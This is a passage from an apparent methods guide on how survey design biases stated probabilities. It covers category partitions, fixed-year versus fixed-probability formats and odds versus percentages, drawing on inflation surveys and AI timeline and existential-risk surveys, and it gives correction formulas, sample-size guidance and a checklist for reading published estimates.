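| Boundaries moved by | Ranges for deflation | Average probability of deflation | Mean inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 points | 9 of 10 | 35.7% | −0.3% |
| −4 points | 7 of 10 | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| Not moved | 5 of 10 | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| +4 points | 3 of 10 | 5.9% | 6.6% |
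| +12 points | 1 of 10 | 3.0% | 8.2% |

The mean forecasts are less reliable than the probabilities of deflation, because calculating a mean requires researchers to assume how far an open range extends. In the version with the lowest ranges, all inflation above zero fell into a single open range. One of the researchers' two methods treats everything in that range as 4% inflation, so someone certain of 7% would appear to expect 4%. This assumption exaggerates the shift in the mean forecasts, but it cannot explain a mean below zero.

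The mixture model with a constant w does not fit these probabilities. Moving the boundaries down by 12 points raised the ignorance prior for deflation by 40 points and the average answer by 26, while moving them up by 12 points lowered the prior by 40 points but the average answer by only 6. The log-odds model fits much better. With a λ of about 0.33, it comes within two points of all five averages.

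A good fit does not prove that the number of ranges caused the whole effect, because moving the boundaries also moves the middle of the scale. People tend to prefer answers near the middle, and they may also think that the middle reflects what the central bank expects. Becker and colleagues treat the uneven size of the effect as some evidence for the second explanation, since a simple bias should work equally in both directions. But the log-odds model also predicts uneven effects, without assuming that people learn anything from the scale.

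After the range question, everyone said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a single best estimate. The ranges they had seen made no clear difference to either answer. Even in the group that had just given deflation an average probability of 36%, nearly everyone said they expected inflation. The ranges apparently affected the probabilities people reported more than their beliefs about inflation.

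Four other versions kept the ends and middle of the scale in place and only split or merged ranges near zero, so they are the study's cleanest test of partition dependence.

| Inflation between | Standard version: ranges / answer | Changed version: ranges / answer | Gap in answers as a share of gap in priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% and 2% | 2 of 10 / 13.0% | 6 of 14 / 20.5% | 33% |
| −2% and 2% | 2 of 10 / 13.0% | 4 of 12 / 17.3% | 32% |
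| −4% and 4% | 4 of 10 / 34.5% | 2 of 8 / 26.6% | 53% |
| −8% and 8% | 6 of 10 / 68.5% | 2 of 6 / 58.9% | 36% |

In every comparison, respondents gave a region more probability when it was divided into more ranges, although the difference in the second row narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold. The standard version has narrow ranges near zero, so it makes households look more confident of low inflation than they are. Similarly, a list of AI dates with narrow ranges for the next ten years would make respondents seem to expect AI sooner than they do.

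The width of the ranges also affected how uncertain people appeared. When the researchers doubled every width, the average standard deviation of a person's forecast rose from 3.1 to 6.1 points. People spread their answers over about six ranges whatever the width, even though someone who expects inflation between 0% and 8% needs three ranges in the standard version and only one if the ranges are four times as wide. Wide date ranges in a questionnaire could therefore make AI researchers look very unsure about timing, while narrow ones could make the same researchers look confident.

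The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, repeated two of the tests in June 2022 with more than 4,000 households. Splitting the ranges near zero raised the average probability of inflation between −2% and 2% from 5.7% to 8.8%. The proportional increase was almost the same as in the United States, but the increase in percentage points was much smaller. Fitting the mixture model requires a w of 0.67 for the Americans and 0.86 for the Germans, whereas the log-odds model gives similar values of λ, 0.51 and 0.57. For unlikely events, a proportional correction may therefore work better across groups than adding or subtracting a fixed number of percentage points.

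Education, financial literacy and knowledge of the central bank's inflation target made little difference to the effect, although people can have all three without a firm view of next year's inflation.

### Ranges built around each person's estimate

A standard scale suits only people whose estimates fall near its middle. In the Bundesbank's household survey, Becker, Duersch and colleagues (2024, *Using point forecasts to anchor probabilistic survey scales*) first asked everyone for a single estimate of inflation. They then gave a random 40% of respondents ranges centred on the respondents' own estimates, and gave the rest the standard ranges centred on zero.

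| Result | Standard ranges | Personal ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average single estimate, given beforehand | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Average forecast calculated from the ranges | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Average standard deviation | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| People who used an open range | 32% | 10% |
| Correlation between single estimate and range forecast | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Personal ranges also led fewer people to give a forecast with two separate peaks, which is often a sign of confusion. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales* (Becker, Dürsch and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which personal ranges improved the answers more than moving the whole scale closer to current inflation did.

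The improvement in consistency is partly automatic. The scale is now centred on each person's own estimate, so someone drawn to the middle will give two answers that agree, whether or not either is right. The narrow ranges are also clustered around that estimate, which may explain some of the fall in stated uncertainty. Personal ranges stop the organisers' guess from influencing everyone in the same direction, but they still influence the answers.

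An AI questionnaire could use the same method by asking for a most likely year and building the ranges around it. It would need a separate route for people who think the event will never happen, since they have no year to put in the middle.

### Fixed years, fixed probabilities and free entry

Organisers can also ask about dates without offering ranges. In a *fixed-year question*, respondents estimate how likely an event is to have happened by a given date. In a *fixed-probability question*, they estimate when the chance of the event will reach a given level, such as 50%. Someone who believes AI has a 50% chance of matching humans by 2045 should give consistent answers to both.

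In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the researchers to the fixed-year format and half to the fixed-probability format. One question asked when AI would outperform people at every task. The answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057) in the fixed-year format and within 17 years (by 2040) in the fixed-probability format. The widely quoted date of 2047 comes from combining the two formats with equal weight.

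Those figures depend on curves that the organisers fitted to each person's three answers. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the original answers, which show the same gap:

| Format | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 10% chance within 5 years; 50% within 20 years; 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed year | 10% chance within 10 years; 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 years |

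One group reached a 50% chance in 20 years and the other in 40, so the curves did not create the difference.

Partition dependence does not explain the gap either. A fixed-year question has two possible outcomes, so the partition should pull answers toward 50%. Correcting for this would lower the answers of 10% and 30% and widen the gap. Respondents might instead treat the three dates as dividing the future into four periods. Equal shares would then give 25%, 50% and 75%, and the median answer for each date was below the corresponding figure.

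Nobody knows why the two formats produce different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, found differences between them in every question about timing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, called for research on why the effect occurs and which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. The outcomes will only partly settle the question. If AI reaches a milestone sooner than respondents to either format predicted, the fixed-probability answers will have been closer, but the fixed-year answers might still have been the better record of what researchers believed.

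Fixed-probability questions let people type in any number of years, which avoids suggesting dates but allows extreme answers. In Adamczewski's figures, the mean time to a 50% chance was 1,310 years and the median was 20, while the mean time to a 90% chance was about 457,000 years and the median was 50. A few enormous numbers can make a mean useless, so organisers should report medians.

This format also has no good answer for someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the event will never happen, because their probability never reaches 90%. A fixed-year question works better, since they can answer 70% or less for every year. Its instructions still need to explain 0% correctly. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told people answering fixed-date questions that 0% means an event is certain never to occur. But someone who is sure that an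 event will happen in 2050 should also answer 0% when asked about 2030.

The answer format still affects stated uncertainty when respondents enter their own numbers. Pavlova, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, found that households appeared less uncertain about inflation when asked for a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value.

How the event is described can matter more than any of these choices. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all *occupations* instead of all *tasks*, the forecast date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The two questions differed in more than wording, because people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. But the 69-year gap is far larger than the 17-year gap between the answer formats, so a questionnaire with balanced dates can still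 produce a misleading forecast.

The safest choice for a new questionnaire is to give each format to a random half of the respondents and publish both results alongside any combined figure. Readers can then see how much the forecast depends on the format.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of answer format on estimates of existential risk comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of other probabilities and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times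 lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

This is a *response-scale effect*, meaning that answers depend on the units and reference points people have for expressing them. It differs from partition dependence because the partition stayed the same. Both questions had two possible outcomes, extinction or survival, so the ignorance prior was 1/2 in both. If the answer format had no influence, any pull toward 1/2 should have been the same. The two effects are easy to confuse because in both cases the number changes although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

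More likely, people had only a vague sense that extinction was improbable and chose numbers that came naturally in the answer format. On a percentage scale, many people think in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format has no such limit, and the examples showed people that very unlikely events can have probabilities in the millionths. Partition dependence and this scale problem need different remedies. Adding or merging categories will not help someone who has no feel for the difference between 1% and 0.001%. Even on a better scale, a long list of catastrophes will still raise the total probability people assign to them.

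The survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it cannot show which mattered more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as "1 in 20 people". Someone expressing the same level of worry might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds. That could explain the direction of the change, but hardly its size, a factor of 750,000. To separate the causes, researchers could show the same examples as percentages, or use odds with examples of more common events.

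Critics have used the result to question how much survey probabilities mean. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites it as proof that how a question is presented can greatly change the answers. One of the panel report's authors replied that this confuses the general problem of framing with the narrower problem of measuring very low probabilities.

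*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues more broadly that forecasters have neither similar past events nor an established theory from which to calculate the risk of extinction from AI, and that their track records on other questions cannot substitute for these. In one of its examples, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another. A form that discourages answers below 1% could therefore inflate estimates of tiny risks, and nobody would be able to detect this from the forecasters' scores.

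AI Impacts doubts that this problem explains the median of 5% in its own survey. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers. AI Impacts adds that only one study is known to have found the odds effect, and that odds may not be the more reliable format even if other studies confirm the effect. The examples could have caused the low answers, since several were extremely unlikely events.

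The tournament's forecasters were probably less affected than the public. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the experts mostly already had views on the risks and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters were evidently willing to give answers below 1%, which fits this argument. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' median was 3%.

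However, "less affected" could still mean a large effect, because the public's answers changed by a factor of 750,000. If the odds format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, the median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. No published study seems to have tested both formats on experts or superforecasters. Until one does, a questionnaire about very unlikely outcomes should at least accept decimals and show respondents their answer as both a percentage and odds.

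## Testing a questionnaire and correcting its answers

Organisers can measure how much their categories affect the answers by running a split-form test. The test adds little work for respondents but needs more of them than many expert surveys attract. Organisers can also use the results to roughly estimate the underlying belief.

### Running a split-form test

1. Choose the event whose probability matters most, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and define it in the same words in every version.
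2. Write at least two lists that knowledgeable colleagues would accept as reasonable, and make sure they give the event clearly different ignorance priors.
3. Write another version that asks for the probability of the event directly.
4. Assign respondents to the versions at random, and put the question near the start of the survey.
5. Add up each respondent's answers for the categories that make up the event, then compare the totals between versions.

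The lists have to be reasonable because the test should show how different the published figure could have been if the organisers had chosen another sensible list. A strange list would show only that people can be swayed.

The question should come early because previous questions may weaken the effect, as may have happened with the IBM question in Ding and Feldman's replication.

Each list should also tell respondents that their answers must add up to 100%. Suleymanov cites a 1974 experiment by Teigen in which totals tended to exceed 100% when people were not told this. They may have judged each item as a separate yes/no question, with an ignorance prior of 1/2. If respondents to a questionnaire did the same, organisers who assumed a prior of 1/5 or 1/7 would calculate the bias incorrectly.

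If one version of a question lists "catastrophe" as a single category and another splits it into misuse, accidents and escaped systems, the second version both adds categories and reminds people of causes. Organisers can separate the two effects with a third version that names all three causes inside a single category. Comparing it with the plain "catastrophe" version shows the effect of the description, and comparing it with the three-category version shows the effect of the partition. Fox and Clemen's business-school test used the same logic.

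The comparison is fairer still if the two lists are the same length, so that both groups fill in the same number of boxes. For example, each list could have six categories, with two catastrophic outcomes in one list and four in the other. The ignorance priors for catastrophe would then be 33% and 67%.

### What different results would mean

The earlier example had a list of five outcomes, one of them catastrophic, and a list of seven, three of them catastrophic. The ignorance prior for catastrophe is 20% for the first list, 42.9% for the second, and 50% for the direct question. The table gives some possible averages and their most likely explanations.

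| List of five | List of seven | Direct question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16.6% | 18% | A similar pull toward equal shares in all three versions |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | Little or no partition dependence, if the groups are large |
| 12% | 16.6% | 10% | The lists influenced people, but few treated the direct question as 50:50 |
| 12% | 12% | 18% | Splitting the category had no effect, so random error or a difference in meaning may have raised the direct answers |
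| 12% | 9% | 18% | The named causes may have led people to read "catastrophe" too narrowly, or the difference is due to chance |

Organisers should compare medians as well as means. If only the means differ, the list probably influenced a minority of respondents. Organisers can also check this by counting how many people gave exactly the ignorance prior. *Beta regression finite mixture models of polarization and priming*, by Smithson, Merkle and Verkuilen, describes a more formal method that treats the answers as coming from several subgroups, each with its own typical response. This method could help distinguish a sample in which everyone shifts slightly from one in which a fifth of the people answer 1/n.

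### How many respondents a test needs

The number of respondents needed depends on the size of the effect and the risk of missing it that the organisers will accept. The table uses the effect sizes from the 2024 replication and a standard formula for comparing two means. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect an effect of the given size, here at the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect in the replication | Cohen's *d* | Respondents per version for 80% power | Respondents per version for 95% power |
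|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest day is a weekday | 0.48 | 70 | 115 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 0.40 | 100 | 160 |
| Sunday is hottest | 0.25 | 250 | 420 |
| Michigan wins lacrosse title | 0.15 | 700 | 1,160 |
| IBM shares rise most | 0.08 | 2,450 | 4,060 |

A test planned using the original experiments' effect sizes would have far too few participants. Ding and Feldman calculated from those effect sizes that 508 people in total would be enough for all four studies. They expected the effects to be overestimates, so they recruited 603, but even that was too few to reliably detect the weakest effects in the table.

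For an AI survey, around 250 to 300 respondents per version is a reasonable minimum. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 4.6-point gap between 12% and 16.6% is 0.23 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power requires about 300 people per version. A survey as large as AI Impacts' in 2023, which had 2,778 respondents, could detect an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations if it used two versions. The 2020 survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers could reliably have detected only effects above about 0.65 standard deviations, which is larger than any in the replication.

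If a small survey finds no difference between answers to versions of a question with different categories, this does not show that the categories were harmless. The organisers should publish the confidence interval for the difference, so that readers can see which effects it rules out. They could also run a larger pilot test with the public. This may reveal confusing descriptions, but it can't show how much experts rely on their beliefs rather than on an even split across the categories, because *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that the bias shrinks with knowledge.

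### Calculating the underlying belief from two versions

Suppose the average for catastrophe is 12% in the list of five and 16.6% in the list of seven. The mixture model treats each answer as w × belief + (1 − w) × ignorance prior. If the belief and w are the same in both groups, subtracting one equation from the other removes the belief:

1 − w = (16.6% − 12%) / (42.9% − 20%) = 4.6 / 22.9 = 0.2

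So w is 0.8. The equal share contributed 0.2 × 20%, or 4 points, to the answer of 12%. Subtracting those 4 points leaves 8, and dividing by 0.8 gives an underlying belief of 10%. The direct question provides a check, because these values predict that its average answer will be 18%.

The log-odds model gives a similar result here, with a λ of 0.66 and a belief of 9%. Their results differ more when answers are low. If the two averages were 2% and 3%, the mixture model would imply a belief of 1.2% and the log-odds model a belief of 0.4%. Asking a third group directly would not show which model is right, because both would predict an answer of about 3.3%. For very unlikely catastrophes, the choice of model can therefore change the corrected figure by a factor of three, even when both models fit the data.

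Correcting an answer also makes it less precise. With 300 people per version and a standard deviation of 20 points, the uncorrected 12% has a margin of error of about 2 points. The corrected 10% has a margin of about 4 points, and w could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. If people gave every category an equal share, their answers would be 20% and 42.9% whatever they believed, and the calculation could not recover their beliefs.

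### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that w is the same for both lists. Suppose the belief is 10% and w is 0.8 for the list of five, but w falls to 0.7 for the list of seven because people find it harder. Their average for the longer list would be 19.9% instead of 16.6%. Organisers would then calculate a w of 0.66 and a belief of 7.8%. If w instead rose to 0.9 for the list of seven, they would calculate a belief of 11.5%.

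The groups must also hold the same beliefs on average. If the people who received the list of seven really believed the risk was 13%, their average answer would be 19%. Organisers would mistake part of that group's greater worry for partition dependence and calculate a belief of 8.5%, which is lower than either group's belief.

Random assignment makes such differences less likely, but small groups can still differ by chance. People may also drop out more often when they receive the longer list. In the replication, 104 of the 707 people who began the survey left during the consent and eligibility questions. This could not make the groups differ, because random assignment came afterwards. Organisers should report how many people left after seeing their version.

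It also helps to test two questions at once, as Fox and Clemen did with share indexes. One group gets the finer list for the first question and the coarser list for the second, and the other group gets the reverse. If one group is more pessimistic, its answers will tend to be higher on both questions, whereas partition dependence will raise each group's answers on a different question.

Even with perfectly matched groups, the calculation gives more influence to people with a higher w. Suppose half the respondents believe the risk is 2% and have a w of 1, while the rest believe it is 18% and have a w of 0.6. The average belief is 10%, but the calculation gives 8%. It underestimates the average whenever people with firm opinions are less worried than the others.

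The method can be tested on real answers from the coin-flip experiment by Benjamin, Moore and Rabin. Each person used four formats to estimate the probability of exactly five heads, so we can calculate a belief from any two formats. The groups are certain to be comparable because they contain the same people, and the calculated beliefs should agree if w is constant.

| Group | Range of uncorrected averages | Range of beliefs calculated from pairs of formats |
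|---|---|---|
| Students | 28% to 34% | 32% to 39% |
| Food-court customers | 20% to 39% | 30% to 51% |

The corrected figures disagree with each other at least as much as the original answers did. The true probability is 24.6%, but the correction shouldn't be judged against it, because people may really have believed that five heads was more likely. The disagreement is a more serious problem, because organisers could have put the customers' belief at 30% or 51% depending on which formats they chose. Organisers should therefore report a correction from two versions alongside the original averages, not in place of them. With a third or fourth version, they can check whether different pairs give similar results.

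### Correcting one person's answers

Researchers don't need to divide respondents into groups if each person answers several overlapping questions. Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction based on this idea in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*.

Imagine someone who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will match human ability before 2035, a 30% chance that this will happen from 2035 to 2044, and a 50% chance that it will happen later or never. With a w of 0.8, the mixture model predicts these answers to separate yes/no questions:

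| Period | Underlying belief | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 20% | 26% |
| 2035–2044 | 30% | 34% |
| Before 2045 | 50% | 50% |

The answers for the two shorter periods add up to 60%, but the answer for the combined period is 50%. Each answer includes 10 percentage points from the equal share (0.2 × 1/2), so adding two answers counts those points twice, while subtracting one answer from another removes them. For example, 50% − 26% leaves 24%, which is 0.8 × 30%.

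*Interior additivity* means that adding a period raises the answer by the same amount whichever other period we add it to. Adding 2035–2044 raises the answer by 24 points whether we add it to "before 2035" or to "2045 or later, or never", where the answer goes from 50% to 74%. The property does not hold at the ends of the scale. Going from an impossible event, with a probability of 0%, to "2035–2044" raises the answer by 34 points.

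Differences between answers can therefore reveal all three beliefs, apart from a common factor:

- Before 2035: 50% − 34% = 16%
- 2035–2044: 50% − 26% = 24%
- 2045 or later, or never: 74% − 34% = 40%

These add up to 80%, which is w. Dividing each by 0.8 gives the person's underlying beliefs, which are 20%, 30% and 50%. A shortcut for finding the weight on the equal share, 1 − w, is to double the amount by which the parts exceed the whole. Here, that is 2 × 10%, or 20%.

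This correction applies whether people start from 50:50 or make random mistakes, because both can produce the same average answers to yes/no questions. But one person's mistakes may be large enough to make a corrected probability negative, so organisers should average answers before subtracting or ask more questions than the minimum. Clemen and Ulu say they have only preliminary evidence that the method reduces partition dependence.

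Suleymanov proposes a similar correction for the power model. It requires a yes/no question about every possibility on a complete list. The analyst converts each answer to odds, raises the odds to the power 1/λ and converts the result back to a probability, choosing the λ that makes the corrected probabilities add up to 100%. In the example, the three separate answers are 26%, 34% and 50%, which add up to 110%. A λ of about 0.77 turns them into 20.4%, 29.6% and 50%, almost the same as the mixture model's correction.

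Applied to the students' separate coin-flip answers, this method recovered beliefs close to the true probabilities, except that the students overestimated five heads and the most extreme results. The recovered beliefs also explained their answers to the lists better than the true probabilities did:

| Format | Typical error using true probabilities | Typical error using recovered beliefs |
|---|---|---|
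| List of three | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| List of five | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| List of eleven | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

This is encouraging, because Suleymanov did not use the lists to recover the beliefs. But each list had its own λ, chosen to fit the answers to that list, so an organiser who had only the yes/no answers could not have predicted the list answers this accurately.

### When earlier answers influence later ones

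Asking one person about overlapping periods creates another problem. A respondent who has answered 26% for "before 2035" and 34% for "2035–2044" may add them and answer 60% for "before 2045". Because the parts then equal the whole, Clemen and Ulu's method would detect no bias and would leave the 60% uncorrected, even though the person's belief is 50%.

Prava and colleagues' model of this situation treats each stated probability as a weighted average of the underlying belief, an equal share and two figures suggested by previous answers. One is the previous answer, which people may repeat or stay close to. The other is the figure that earlier answers logically imply, such as 60% in the example. A project report in Grantome, a database of research grants, calls these influences "previous response carryover" and "logical carryover".

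If the person moves a fifth of the way from 50% toward 60%, they answer 52%. That is 8 percentage points below 60%, so the shortcut would put the weight on the equal share at 2 × 8%, or 16%, instead of 20%. Even weak carryover can therefore make partition dependence look smaller than it is.

The researchers estimated the beliefs and weights together by *weighted least squares*, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the model's predictions and the person's answers, and counts answers with less random error more heavily. This method needs many questions. With four date ranges, there are three beliefs to estimate, because the fourth follows from the others, and three weights for the other influences. Estimating these six values would take at least six answers, and with only six there would be no way to check the fit.

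The team used probabilities from students and from a wider group who took a web survey. They found partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same screen. Better design reduced the biases but did not eliminate them.

The project also developed a correction for overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The researchers used questions with known answers to confirm, on new data, that this correction improved accuracy. They could not check the correction for partition dependence this way, because it estimates underlying beliefs, which nobody can observe. They recommend comparing the original and corrected probabilities to see whether the difference would change a study's result or a decision. This comparison would also be useful in an AI survey. For example,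 if the risk is above a funder's threshold both before and after correction, the exact value of w does not matter to that funder.

### Combining experts who divide the question differently

Some experts may find the organisers' categories unnatural. An engineer might want to divide AI catastrophes by technical cause, and a historian by how governments respond. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, argues that forcing experts to use the same categories could make their probabilities less informative. Bordley's method lets each expert use a different partition, then uses their probabilities to update the beliefs of a client, the person who wants the advice.

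A simple example shows how an expert's answer can be useful even if it does not mention the event the client cares about. Suppose the client starts with these beliefs:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Slow AI progress | 5% | 55% | 60% |

An engineer says that fast progress has a 60% chance but has no opinion about catastrophe. If the client fully trusts the engineer about progress and learns nothing else from the answer, both figures in the first row increase by half and both figures in the second fall by a third, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 18.3%. The client could update again on the answer of a second expert who divided the future differently, but would also have to consider how much the two experts' knowledge overlaps.

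This approach depends heavily on the client's starting table, which determines what each expert's answer implies about the other categories. It also solves a different problem from partition dependence, since experts who choose their own categories can still lean toward giving them equal probabilities. A client could correct each expert's probabilities before combining them, but would need several answers from each expert to estimate w.

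*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* presents another method that does not require everyone to answer every question. It also accepts *incoherent* probabilities, ones that break the rules of probability, such as parts that exceed the whole. This would be useful for a survey that asks about both individual scenarios and the total risk. But coherent probabilities can still be biased. Answers to a scenario list already add up to 100%, and the partition may have influenced all of them.

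### Other possible remedies

No published study seems to have tested warning respondents about partition dependence. The closest evidence suggests a warning would not be enough. Fox and Clemen's students and the sports traders studied by Sonnemann and colleagues showed the bias even though they had good reason to think the categories were arbitrary. A warning might also lead people to overcorrect by deliberately making their answers unequal. Organisers who want to use one should give it to a random half of the sample.

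Letting respondents write their own categories would prevent one author's list from influencing everyone, and might suit interviews with a few experts. But it has not been tested directly as a remedy, and the gain in consistency from personal ranges in the Bundesbank's inflation survey was partly automatic. Organisers who allow personal categories should record them, because calculating each person's ignorance prior requires the number of categories.

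Averaging the results of different versions makes an estimate less dependent on one list, but does not remove the bias. In the earlier example, the average of 12% and 16.6% is 14.3%, which is further from the belief of 10% than the 12% from the list of five. Averaging replaces the two ignorance priors with their average, here 31.4%, so it cancels the bias only if that average equals the belief. For an unlikely catastrophe, averaging several versions with high priors will still give too high an estimate.

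*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that asking for lower and upper probabilities does not remove the bias either. But when the question suggested one partition and a different one was correct, some people in those studies widened their range to include the probabilities from both. Someone unsure whether to treat a question as having two possible outcomes or seven, one for each day of the week, might answer "14% to 50%", which shows uncertainty that a single number would hide.

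Ranges are therefore worth collecting as well as a single estimate. If they become wider when the list changes, respondents may be unsure how to divide the question. But a wide range can also reflect uncertainty about AI itself, so organisers still need different versions of the questionnaire to tell the two apart.

### A checklist for reading a published estimate

- **Find the exact question.** Check what it asked respondents to assume, which date it used and whether the published figure is a mean or a median.
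- **Calculate the ignorance prior.** In a list, divide the number of categories that count as the event by the total number of categories. For a direct yes/no question, use 50%. For a chain of n premises, use (1/2)^n.
- **See how strong the bias could have been.** If the mean in a list is below the ignorance prior, divide the mean by the prior. Under the mixture model, the result is the highest possible value of 1 − w. A mean of 9% with a prior of 20%, for example, gives 0.45.
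- **Try more than one correction.** For a list or a direct question, subtract (1 − w) × the prior from the mean, then divide by w. The mean of 9% becomes 7.8% if w is 0.9 and 5.3% if w is 0.75. For answers of a few per cent or less, try the log-odds model as well.
- **Look for other versions.** Check whether the organisers randomly varied the categories, how many people received each version and whether they published the results separately.
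- **Compare like with like.** Before treating a difference between two surveys as a change of opinion, check that both used the same categories, assumptions and answer format.
- **Check what the list leaves out.** Look for a catch-all category, and for routes to catastrophe that a chain of premises excludes.
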